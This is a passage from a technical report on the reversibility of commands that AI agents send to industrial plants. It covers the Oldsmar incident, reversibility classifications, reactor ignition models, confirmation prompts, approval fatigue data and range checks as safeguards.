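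The harm from a wrong setpoint also depends on what the equipment can deliver, which may have provided a further margin of safety here. Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, told Krebs on Security (2021) that the plant could not physically have increased the dose a hundredfold, and that any change would have been gradual enough for operators to step in. But Idaho National Laboratory describes the new level as lethal. The two statements are compatible if the laboratory means the number on the screen and Weiss means what the pumps could deliver.

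The speed of the recovery also depended on luck. The operator happened to be watching when the cursor moved, and the new value was 111 times the old one. A change from 100 to 150 would have been much easier to miss. The operator had also seen the cursor move at 8 am that day but had not been concerned, because supervisors often logged in remotely. An agent that writes directly to a controller does not move a cursor, so an operator would see only a new number, and only if the right screen was open.

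Who made the change remains in dispute. Three days after the incident, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) that an unknown person had gained remote access for three to five minutes. Idaho National Laboratory relied on public information from this period and treats the case as an attack.

A day after the announcement, WaterISAC, the security network for US water utilities, suggested another explanation in *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021). An authorized user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros, a slip much like saying "twenty" for "two". Typing 111 in front of the two zeros of the original 100 would give 11,100.

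In March 2023, Braithwaite told a conference that the incident was a "non-event". According to his account in Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it by "banging on his keyboard". The FBI was more cautious in its own statement, telling the Tampa Bay Times that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident (*Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says*, 2023). That statement did not establish employee error, and in April 2023 the sheriff's office still described its investigation as open. An employee's error seems at least as plausible as an intrusion, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

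If Braithwaite is right, the error at Oldsmar spread almost entirely through people's decisions. The lye setting was back at 100 on the afternoon of February 5. By his account, detectives learned that five computers at the plant allowed remote access and assumed that someone had used it for an attack. A press conference followed, then a four-month FBI investigation and a federal warning to other water utilities. City managers in the area found it easier to get money for cybersecurity.

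Braithwaite also said the employee kept his job, since he had done the right thing by reporting what he saw. People who expect to lose their jobs over a slip will probably take longer to report the next one, which leaves less of the recovery window.

The two explanations call for different precautions. The city disabled its remote access software, which would stop an intruder but not an employee at the plant's keyboard. A tighter limit on how far a setting can move in one step would have caught an employee's mistake. CISA recommends a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which would work in either case, whatever number someone enters.

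## Which effects of a command can be reversed

At Oldsmar, an operator undid the error by restoring the previous setting, because the plant had barely begun to respond to the new one. Restoring a setting would not separate two parts that a machine had glued together. Most commands to industrial equipment fall between these two cases, and researchers have proposed several ways to classify them.

### Three classifications

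Attard and colleagues classify factory operations by whether and how they can be undone. An operation is *directly reversible* if its opposite undoes it, as when a mobile robot moves one unit left and then one unit right. It is *indirectly reversible* if undoing it takes other steps. For example, a robot that has pushed a tray of chips into a storage unit has to grasp the tray before it can pull it out. If a robot has taken the last item from the storage unit, undoing this requires putting the item back and notifying the other robots that the storage unit is no longer empty. Soldering and gluing are *irreversible*, since no obvious operation recovers the parts.

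*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) studies the tools AI agents use to change files, databases, access rights and public information. It uses five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's own record of events from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the record by deleting its latest part, but only some changes to the world can be reversed. The paper then sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

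The classes line up roughly as follows:

| What it takes to get back | Attard and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing changed | No class | R0, no effect | Idempotent |
| The opposite action | Directly reversible | R1, restorable | Reversible |
| Other steps that lead to the same state | Indirectly reversible | R1, restorable | Reversible |
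| A further action that leaves an acceptable difference | Indirectly reversible, if the new state counts as equivalent | R2, compensable | Compensable |
| A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | No class | R3, hard to recover | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost |
| There is no way back | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Irreversible |

The three agree most at the two ends of the scale. They also agree that some effects cannot be reversed exactly but have an acceptable substitute, though they disagree about which effects these are. For example, Attard and colleagues count throwing away a damaged tray and fetching a new one as an indirect reversal. Waghmare and Sufi would probably call that compensation, since the damaged chips are gone.

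Classifications differ most on a robot's move. It is the standard example of a directly reversible operation, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in R3, where the agent must by default ask before each action. Both positions make sense, because the first concerns whether a reverse operation exists and the second whether an agent should rely on it without a person. R3 is the safer default for an agent that commands machines, but it groups moving an empty robot half a meter with overheating a reactor, so an operator can learn little from it about what undo can achieve.

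The term "idempotent" can also mislead in a plant. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. In the usual sense, where repeating a command has no further effect, setting a tank to 96 °C is also idempotent, but it still heats the tank. Software that assumed idempotent commands never need undoing would miss the example that opens this report.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

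According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration is possible only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent concerned can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

*Prior-state capture*, which is recording, before carrying out an action, everything needed to reverse it, meets only the first condition. An audit log may also meet only that condition, since it can contain the exact old value without giving anyone the right to restore it.

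The condition about outsiders comes from office work, where the outsider might be someone who has read an email. In a plant, equipment and materials also act on a change, often within seconds, so it seems right to extend the condition to them. Five common commands then compare like this:

| Command | Is the earlier state on record? | Can the agent write it back? | What may have acted on the change? | What undo can achieve |
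|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a robot arm | If the controller stored the starting position | If the path is clear | Nothing, if the arm touched nothing | Exact restoration |
| Change a setpoint | If the tool saved the old value | Usually | The heater, and then the contents | Exact restoration of the number, but not always of the contents |
| Edit a control program | If someone kept the old version | Often only with an engineer's approval | The machine, once the PLC runs the new version | Exact restoration before the first run |
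| Glue two parts | Yes, but it does not help | No | The glue, once it sets | Replacement of the parts |
| Mix two chemicals | Perhaps the amounts | Rarely | The chemicals themselves | Separation in some cases, disposal in others |

A robot arm can return exactly to its starting position only if its controller has a record of that position. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014), which concerns a programming language for assembly robots, distinguishes steps that are always reversible, steps that never are, and steps that become reversible only after the robot has carried them out. A command that names only a destination belongs to the third group, because the robot could start from anywhere. Moving the arm back may not undo its effects on the parts it handled. It may have deformed a part or clicked two parts together, or it may be unable to return a part to the feeder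 it came from.

Authority matters more for a program edit. If an agent can load a new version into the PLC but only an engineer can approve restoring an old one, the edit fails the condition about acting without help, even with a perfect backup. The machine runs the wrong program until the engineer responds.

Whether mixing can be reversed depends on the substances. Evaporation can recover salt from salt water, though it takes time and energy. If the chemicals react with each other, the original substances no longer exist, and most plants have no practical way to get them back. An agent's tool might be called "open feed valve" in both cases, so the name alone may not show whether the effect can be reversed.

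### A formal definition

The theory of automated planning makes the idea of a way back precise. Write *s* for the state before an action *a*, and *a*(*s*) for the state after it. The action is reversible in *s* if there is a sequence π of available actions such that

π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action *uniformly* reversible over a set of starting states if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it whenever it is taken from a state in that set.

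That stricter test distinguishes between two commands that have the same effect on a tank set to 80 °C. "Raise the setpoint by 16 °C" is uniformly reversible because lowering it by 16 °C restores any starting value, as long as no limit gets in the way. "Set it to 96 °C" is not uniformly reversible, because tanks that started at 80 °C and 75 °C both end up with a setpoint of 96 °C, and no fixed command can return both to their original setpoints. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses the general rule that if an action overwrites a value its preconditions did not specify, no single procedure can guarantee the way back from every state.

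Absolute commands are therefore safer to repeat but harder to reverse than relative ones, unless the tool has saved the old value.

The definition doesn't specify which actions count as available. If a command overheats a tank, an agent that can change only the temperature setpoint has to wait for the tank to lose its heat, while an operator who can also open a cooling-water valve can cool it faster. The operator may therefore be able to reverse the command within ten minutes, while the agent may need a few hours or be too late to save the batch.

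It also doesn't specify what the state includes. A batch that overheated and cooled down has returned to its original state if only temperature counts, but it may be in a very different state if the composition of its contents counts too. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an accident in which this difference mattered. A batch overheated to almost 50 °C while staff were feeding in a reactant. They stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was below the required range, and started feeding again.

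The lower temperature slowed the reaction, so unreacted material built up. When the feed was complete, the cooling could no longer control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. Its top landed about 150 meters away. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost the company £2 million. The staff's correction of the high temperature had created a more dangerous state than the original one.

### Reversing several commands

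A user who asks for undo may want to reverse the last five commands, not just the last one. Attard and colleagues call a sequence directly reversible if performing the opposite operations in reverse order returns the system to its starting state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has software look for a reverse sequence before an agent acts and scores the sequence by its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of zero.

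Often, though, a full reversal is unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues tested this with simulated office tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user changed the request partway through. One method went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request. Another compensated for everything and started again. An AI judge rated the two methods similarly for quality, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second.

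The same approach could save a lot of work in a plant, but even the steps worth keeping need a check before production resumes. Unlike an office agent's booking, which is still valid an hour later, a heated tank may have cooled in that time.

### The cost of getting back

Reversing an action may be possible but take more effort than the result is worth. Canonaco and colleagues therefore ask whether an action is reversible within a budget *k*. A *weak* budget is enough for the easiest successful route back from each possible outcome, while a *strong* budget is enough even if the recovery takes its most demanding course.

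In one example, a shopping agent has placed an order and must undo it so that the item is back in its cart. Most actions cost 1 unit, but returning a delivered item costs 10. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart for 3 units. If it has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. The item may also sell out just before the agent adds it, and the agent then has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

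The theory still counts such a recovery as guaranteed because it assumes that an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. That assumption does not always hold in factories. Attard and colleagues point out that a robot uses battery power and wears its parts each time it retraces its route. They cite a method that gives the robot a fixed number of tokens for retries. A robot that needs 12 attempts but has tokens for only 5 cannot recover in practice.

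Canonaco and colleagues classified 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Their method found a possible way back for 900 of them, but a guaranteed one with a limited cost for only 383. For another 506, the guarantee relied on unlimited retries. "Reversible" can therefore mean anything from a possible way back to a guaranteed one with a limited cost. The proportions are weak evidence about factories, since 504 of those 506 actions came from a single problem and the method could not classify 813 actions at all.

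Time, like money, can limit which effects can be reversed. Engineers have no direct measure of how likely a runaway reaction is, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability*. They instead assess how fast it would develop, and therefore whether anyone would have time to regain control of the temperature.

### A process with two resting points

In some processes, restoring the old setting works up to a certain moment and then stops working, although another way back remains. A simple model has this property:

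d*x*/d*t* = *u* + 3*x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the condition of the process, for example a temperature on some convenient scale, and *u* is a setting that an agent can change. The right-hand side gives the rate at which *x* changes. The process can rest wherever that rate is zero, which for *u* = 0 is at *x* = −1.73, *x* = 0 and *x* = +1.73. The two outer points are stable, so the process returns to them after a small disturbance. The point at 0 is unstable, so even the slightest disturbance sends the process toward one of the outer points.

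Suppose the process is resting at −1.73 when an operator mistakenly has the agent set *u* = 3. There is now only one resting point, at about 2.10, and *x* starts to climb toward it. The time it takes to reach 0 is

*T* = ∫ d*x* / (3 + 3*x* − *x*³) ≈ 1.15

where the integral runs from −1.73 to 0. Whether restoring *u* = 0 is enough depends on whether *x* has passed 0 by then:

| Time until someone restores *u* = 0 | *x* at that moment | Where *x* settles | Further time to get within 5% of it |
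|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.73 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.36 | −1.73 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | −0.14 | −1.73 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | +0.16 | +1.73 | 1.2 |
| Much later | +2.10 | +1.73 | 0.2 |

Restoring the setting after 1.1 time units brings back the old condition, but restoring it after 1.2 does not. In both cases, an agent that reads back the setting will find *u* = 0 and could report a successful rollback. Only a measurement of *x* can distinguish the two outcomes, and it may take a while because *x* moves slowly at first in either direction when it is close to 0.

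To bring the process back from +1.73, the operator has to set *u* below −2, because the term 3*x* − *x*³ reaches a maximum of 2 at *x* = 1 and a weaker input cannot overcome it. At *u* = −1.5, for instance, *x* falls to 1.38 and stays there. At *u* = −3, *x* falls below 0 after 1.15 time units, and from then on the operator can return *u* to 0 and let the process settle at −1.73.

Formally, the mistaken command is still reversible, at least to any accuracy that matters. But reversing it now requires a setting that the plant may never use in normal operation and that an interlock might well block. In Attard and colleagues' terms, the command has changed from directly to indirectly reversible without anyone touching the controls.

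Small errors can be undone at any time. If the agent sets *u* = 1.5, the process settles at −1.38 and returns to its original state whenever someone restores *u* to 0, even a month later. A deadline exists only when *u* is above 2, and it gets shorter as the error grows. At *u* = 6 it is about 0.37 time units, a third of the deadline at *u* = 3. Limiting the agent's commands to values below 2 would therefore help more here than a faster undo button.

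### Ignition in chemical reactors

Chemical engineers know this pattern from reactions that give off heat. *Understanding Multiple Steady-State Behavior*, a teaching module from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, explains it for a stirred tank with a temperature-controlled jacket. As the reactor gets hotter, the heat the reaction generates follows an S-shaped curve, while the heat the jacket removes follows a straight line. The reactor can run steadily where the two cross, which happens at three points for some jacket temperatures. As in the model, it does not stay at the middle one.

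If an operator slowly raises the jacket temperature, the reactor warms gradually until the jacket reaches a limit. Just beyond that limit, the reactor jumps to a much higher temperature, which engineers call ignition. Lowering the jacket temperature back past the same limit does not reverse the jump. The reactor stays hot until the jacket falls below a second, lower limit, and then its temperature drops back, which engineers call extinction.

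The jacket temperature corresponds to *u*, and the two limits to +2 and −2. If an agent raised the jacket temperature above the ignition limit and then returned it to a starting value between the two limits, the reactor would stay hot. After the same two commands, a tank of water would return to its original temperature.

Settings other than temperature can also have this effect. *Manifold Learning for Organizing Unstructured Sets of Process Observations* (2018) describes it for hydrogen burning in air, where the setting is the average time the gas spends in the reactor. Lengthening that time ignites the mixture, and operators then have to shorten it to a separate extinction limit to put the flame out.

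Real reactors can also oscillate, unlike the model, because their temperature and composition both change. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (Ball and Gray, 2012) notes that a system with a single changing variable cannot oscillate. In its calculations for a reactor that makes the explosive RDX, ignition under one set of conditions led to a steady temperature of about 40 °C, which is not necessarily a runaway. But as the coolant temperature was lowered to bring the reactor's temperature down, growing oscillations carried it to about 49 °C before the reaction died down. An agent that expected cooling to lower the temperature smoothly would have misjudged the most dangerous part of the recovery.

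### Why labels can mislead

If a command is directly reversible for only 1.15 time units, a fixed reversibility label on its tool will be wrong part of the time. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with a much simpler action, closing a browser tab that contains unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. They concluded that a tool's name is not enough to decide its label. Their experiments on restoring files after later edits support this conclusion.

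People can also disagree about a label when the facts are the same. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse, and 6 were lower. Agreement was lowest for R1, the label for restorable tools. Of the 31 tools the draft had labelled R1, Sufi kept one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

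This matters because R1 is the highest class at which their suggested policy lets an agent change something and tell the user afterward. If the review is right, the draft would have let agents act alone in many cases where the old state could not be fully restored. But the review is weak evidence of how often that happens, because Sufi is a coauthor who saw AI suggestions first and approved most of them in batches. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so it does not represent the whole list.

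Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could perform the recovery, which are two of the conditions for exact restoration. Nobody can judge either from a tool's name. Two engineers in a plant could easily disagree about "write setpoint" in the same way, if one is thinking of the stored number and the other of the batch it affects.

Tool developers' labels are also not enough to determine which effects can be reversed. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a developer can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but there is no label for compensation. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, and the result differed from their draft classification for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 tools, the choice of label would have changed whether the agent asked for approval.

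One response is to work out from the current state, each time, whether a command can be reversed. In the system that Kang and colleagues built, some ways of undoing an action count only if a stated condition holds at that moment. They describe the reverse sequence the system finds as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will succeed. In simulated customer service, the system raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and stronger models often did worse with it. The scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented, but they suggest that blocking actions for lack of a way to reverse them can lower task performance.

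A label that depends on the equipment's state can also be wrong if a sensor gives a false signal like the one at Milford Haven. Fixed labels at least avoid this problem, and an agent can look them up before it acts.

A more useful label would state the conditions under which the command can be reversed. For example, if a tank's contents spoil at 90 °C and warm by about another 2 °C after the heater is turned down, the label could state that the tool has saved the old setpoint, that the operator on shift may restore it, and that restoring it will prevent spoilage only while the contents are below 88 °C.

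## Confirmation before a command is carried out

When an operator tells the agent to raise the tank's temperature by 20%, the software can hold the command until a person approves it. Whether this stops a mistaken command depends on what the confirmation request shows and who answers it.

A prompt that reads only "Approve?" gives the operator time to think but no new information. An operator who said "twenty percent" but believes they said "two percent" will approve the increase. A read-back shows the machine, the variable, the old value and the new value before the agent makes the change: "Tank 1, temperature setpoint: 80 °C to 96 °C. Approve?" An operator who expected 81.6 °C has a good chance of catching the slip before the heater responds.

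Many prompts show the agent's command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains. Similarly, a prompt in a plant could accurately read "adjust temperature setpoint, 20, percent" but leave the operator to work out that the new setpoint would be 96.

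As with the agent's replies, neither kind of prompt helps an operator who wrongly believes that the recipe calls for 96 °C.

### A second person

A colleague could catch that mistake by looking up the recipe, but probably not by only asking "96, right?", because they would be relying on the operator's belief.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors, has rules for this. In a course for the US nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, include a worksheet for estimating how likely a further failure is after an earlier one. The answer depends on how much the two tasks have in common. If *P* is the chance that an independent checker would miss an error, the worksheet gives these results:

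| Who checks, and when | Chance of missing the error | If *P* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The same crew, in the same place, right away | 1 | 100% |
| The same crew, in a different place, right away | (1 + *P*)/2 | 50.5% |
| A different crew, right away | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 15% |
| A different crew, later | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 6% |
| A checker with no dependence on the first person | *P* | 1% |

Under a literal reading of the worksheet, an operator who confirms their own command a second after giving it gets no credit for the check. That seems too harsh for a read-back, since people catch many of their own slips. The formulas are judgment-based rules for nuclear plants rather than measurements of people checking AI agents, but they show why approval from a second person sitting beside the operator may add little.

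Each extra signature also adds less protection. Under the same rules, a third person in the chain misses at least one in seven of the errors that reach them, and a fourth misses at least half.

### Select before operate

Electric utilities have long used a two-step command for equipment such as circuit breakers. IEC 61850, a communication standard for electrical substations, calls it *select before operate*. DNP3, a protocol common in electric and water utilities, has the same two steps. In the IEC standard's fuller version, the sequence runs as follows:

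1. The control software selects the breaker and sends the value it intends to write, such as "open". The device can check the request before anything moves.
2. While the breaker is selected, the device accepts control requests only from the software that selected it.
3. The software sends the operate command, or cancels.
4. The device monitors the result and reports whether the operation succeeded.

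The standard calls this version "enhanced security". NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) warns that the term has nothing to do with cybersecurity. With "normal security", the selection does not include the value, and Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that the device sends no final report on the outcome. The standard also allows direct control, which skips the selection. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, direct control cannot prevent conflicts when several clients write at once. The agent tools that Hofmann and colleagues built resemble direct control because they write to the PLC in one step.

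Select before operate prevents two controllers from operating the same breaker at the same time, and the final report is better evidence than an agent's claim of success. But the protocol does not require a person to check anything between the two steps. If an operator says "open breaker 12" and means breaker 21, an agent can select breaker 12 and operate it within a fraction of a second, and the device will accept both messages. For the operator to catch the mistake, the agent's software would have to show which breaker it has selected and wait for confirmation before operating it.

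If a colleague lowers the tank's setpoint to 75 °C while the operator is still checking a read-back of "80 °C to 96 °C", the operator would be approving a change from a value that is no longer current. The software should either reserve the setpoint during the read-back so that no one else can change it, or read it again before carrying out the command and repeat the read-back if it has changed.

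The forms of confirmation compare like this:

| What goes wrong | "Approve?" | Read-back | Second person with the recipe | Select before operate, with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator wrongly believes the recipe calls for 96 °C | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it | Misses it |
| The operator says "twenty" for "two" | Misses it, unless the operator already has doubts | Can catch it | Can catch it | Misses it |
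| The agent picks the wrong tank | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it, if they know which tank the operator meant | Misses it |
| The agent gets the unit or sign wrong | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it, if the result departs from the recipe | Misses it |
| The agent applies the increase twice | Misses it, unless the extra prompt looks odd | Can catch it, because the second prompt starts at 96 °C | Can catch it | Misses it |
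| Someone else changes the same setting at the same time | Misses it | Can catch it, if the software reads the old value again | Misses it | Prevents it |

### A thousand commands

A confirmation prompt gives operators a chance to catch a wrong command, but they may not catch it. Suppose operators give an agent 1,000 commands, 40 of them wrong, and have to confirm every one. If they catch 80% of the errors, they stop 32 and let 8 through. They also have to answer prompts for the 960 correct commands, which is 30 unnecessary interruptions for each error they stop.

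*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives an idea of how much time confirmation takes and how often people refuse correct actions. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride and answering email. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent 142 seconds on the prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, 1,000 confirmations would take 2.2 hours. They also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. At the same rate, operators in the plant would refuse about 57 correct commands, which is more than the number of errors they would catch.

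The largest measurement comes from software development, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch errors. If 40 commands in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 96% of them, and a reviewer who approves 97% could still be stopping 30 of the 40.

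In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt per session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Applied to the 1,000 commands, these catch rates give:

| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Errors stopped | Errors that get through | Correct commands interrupted per error stopped |
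|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption | 32 | 8 | 30 |
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | 6.8 | 33.2 | 141 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 5.4 | 34.6 | 176 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 2 | 38 | 480 |

At 5%, the operators do nearly all the work of confirmation for almost none of the benefit.

These rates may not apply to a control room. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas plant operators know their equipment and have to live with the result. Anthropic also published its figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its automatic check. On the other hand, seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than an operator who meets one error in 25 commands. Both studies tested whether people notice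 something they did not ask for. Neither measured how often a read-back helps operators catch their own slips, which is a different task.

Developers' own accounts fit the pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

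How plausible a wrong action looks probably matters as much as fatigue. Among Yan's participants who approved each action separately, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Similarly, an operator would probably be more likely to approve a wrong but plausible value of 96 °C than the 11,100 parts per million at Oldsmar.

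### Asking less often

If repetition makes people careless, fewer prompts may stop more errors. Suppose the software asks for confirmation of only the 200 commands with the most serious possible effects, and these include 30 of the 40 errors. If operators stay alert enough to catch 80% of those errors, they stop 24, and the prompts interrupt 170 correct commands. Asking for confirmation of all 1,000 commands, at a catch rate of 17%, would stop about 7 errors. The numbers for the selective prompts are invented, but selective prompts would stop more errors as long as operators caught more than about 23% of the 30.

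A plant should probably not leave each operator to decide which commands need confirmation. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% of such actions overall.

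Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent pause in three situations: when a required value is missing, when it cannot verify the current state, and when it lacks authority for a high-impact step. If it lacks authority, it should state the consequences and ask for explicit approval. The mistaken command "Raise the temperature by 20%" is complete, so only a rule about authority would trigger a prompt, such as a rule requiring approval for any change above 5 °C. In preliminary tests, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Developers have little incentive to add such pauses while benchmarks penalize them. Hofmann and colleagues' test, for example, counted a clarifying question as a failure.

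The agent can also ask the operator to confirm a whole plan at once. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of them must have changed their minds or preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught errors, but it does suggest that people read plans. In a plant, the agent could present "heat tank 1 from 80 °C to 96 °C, hold for an hour, then start the transfer pump" as one request, and the operator could judge whether the steps make sense together.

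### Approving first or reviewing afterwards

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should often judge an agent's actions after it has carried them out, an approach it calls *post-facto validation*. Its software runs the actions that a language model proposes, lets the user undo them where possible, and otherwise limits the damage, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

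The argument rests on the claim that results are easier to judge than proposals. In its example, someone who has baked a cake would do better to taste it than to check the recipe. In a plant, a temperature curve that climbs past 82 °C may well alert an operator who clicked through the read-back. Reviewing results can also reveal a mistaken aim, which no read-back can, because the product may come out wrong even when every number is what the operator intended. And the operator can review ten changes together at a quiet moment instead of being interrupted ten times.

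In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent edits files inside a project without approval, because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

The argument for approving a command before it runs is that a plant often can't reverse the result, so checking afterwards may be too late. GoEx's strongest form of undo holds a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, so nothing becomes permanent before then. Heat can't be held back this way once a heater has delivered it. In GoEx's more flexible form, the language model writes the undo action itself, and Patil and colleagues accept that this action may be wrong once for a new type of request to an online service. That risk is reasonable for a misdirected chat message but not for a reactor. They also concede that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process rather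 than the result.

Companies seem to favor human approval for serious actions but have done less to prepare for when it fails. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only 4 of the 25 had tested an incident scenario. The sample is very small, but practicing recovery is more important when an approval step misses errors.

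### When a plant can afford to review afterwards

Comparing the recovery window with the time between operator reviews shows whether a review can catch an error in time. In the earlier example, the tank's contents spoil after 20 minutes and a correction takes six minutes to take effect, so someone has to notice the error within 14 minutes. An operator who reviews the agent's changes every 10 minutes will be in time if the review exposes the error, but one who reviews them every 15 minutes may lose the batch.

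The plant must also be able to restore the old value and limit what the agent can do in the meantime. Many changes to stored settings easily meet these conditions. If the agent stores 96 °C for recipe B and the plant won't run that recipe until next week, an engineer can review the change tomorrow. Starting the spray-coating robot doesn't meet the conditions, because the coating is on the cables within seconds.

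Where both methods are safe, cost can decide. Let *c* be the time one confirmation takes, *p* the share of commands that are wrong, *k* the share of errors that confirmation catches, and *L* the average loss from an error that gets through, after any undo. Confirmation saves time on average if

*L* > *c* / (*pk*)

With *c* = 8 seconds, *p* = 0.04 and *k* = 0.8, the threshold is 250 seconds, or about four minutes. A wrong setpoint that an operator can correct in one minute does not justify a prompt, but one that ruins a day's production does. If the catch rate *k* falls to 5%, the threshold rises to about 67 minutes. The formula leaves out injuries, which nobody should weigh against an operator's time, and it treats *k* as fixed, although every unnecessary prompt may lower it.

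A middle course is to stop for confirmation at chosen points during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically work from start to finish and that users inspect only the final result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm at intermediate points. For the tank, a sensible point would be just before the transfer pump starts, while the contents are still in one place and an operator can cool them.

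### A system with both

In *VAL*, Lawley and MacLellan (2024) tested a system that combined confirmation with an undo button. Twelve people taught a software agent to make onion soup in a simple cooking game by explaining the steps in ordinary language. After interpreting part of an instruction, the system asked the user to confirm or correct the interpretation. The undo button returned the game and the agent's knowledge to their state at the previous request for input.

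Ten of the 12 participants used undo, with a median of six uses across all 12, even though they were also confirming the system's interpretations. Many found the confirmations tedious. They did not simply approve everything, since they rejected between 3% and 19% of the interpretations, depending on the type and the language model, but they still needed undo. Because everyone had both features, the study did not measure how well either would have worked alone. It also took place in a game, where undo can restore used ingredients perfectly, which may not be possible with industrial equipment.

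Lawley and MacLellan suggest stricter confirmation early in a conversation, when one error can spoil everything that follows, and relying on undo later. That order suits a game in which every step is reversible. In a plant, the last step may be irreversible, such as gluing parts together, so the agent should ask for confirmation before any step that can't be undone, however late it comes in the task.

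## Checking a command against plant state and simulation

Because operators sometimes approve wrong commands, software can also check each command before it reaches the controller. It can compare the new value with an allowed range, limit how fast the value changes, check whether the interlocks allow the command in the machine's current state, and simulate the result. Each successive check needs more detailed information about the plant and catches some errors that the earlier ones miss.

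### Range and rate of change

A range check needs only the new value and a stored minimum and maximum. Suppose a tank is set to 80 °C and its allowed range is 60 °C to 100 °C. A 20% increase gives 96 °C, which passes, but running the same command again gives 115.2 °C, which the check rejects. For a relative command like this one, the software has to calculate the new setpoint before checking it, because the "20" in the tool call is a percentage.

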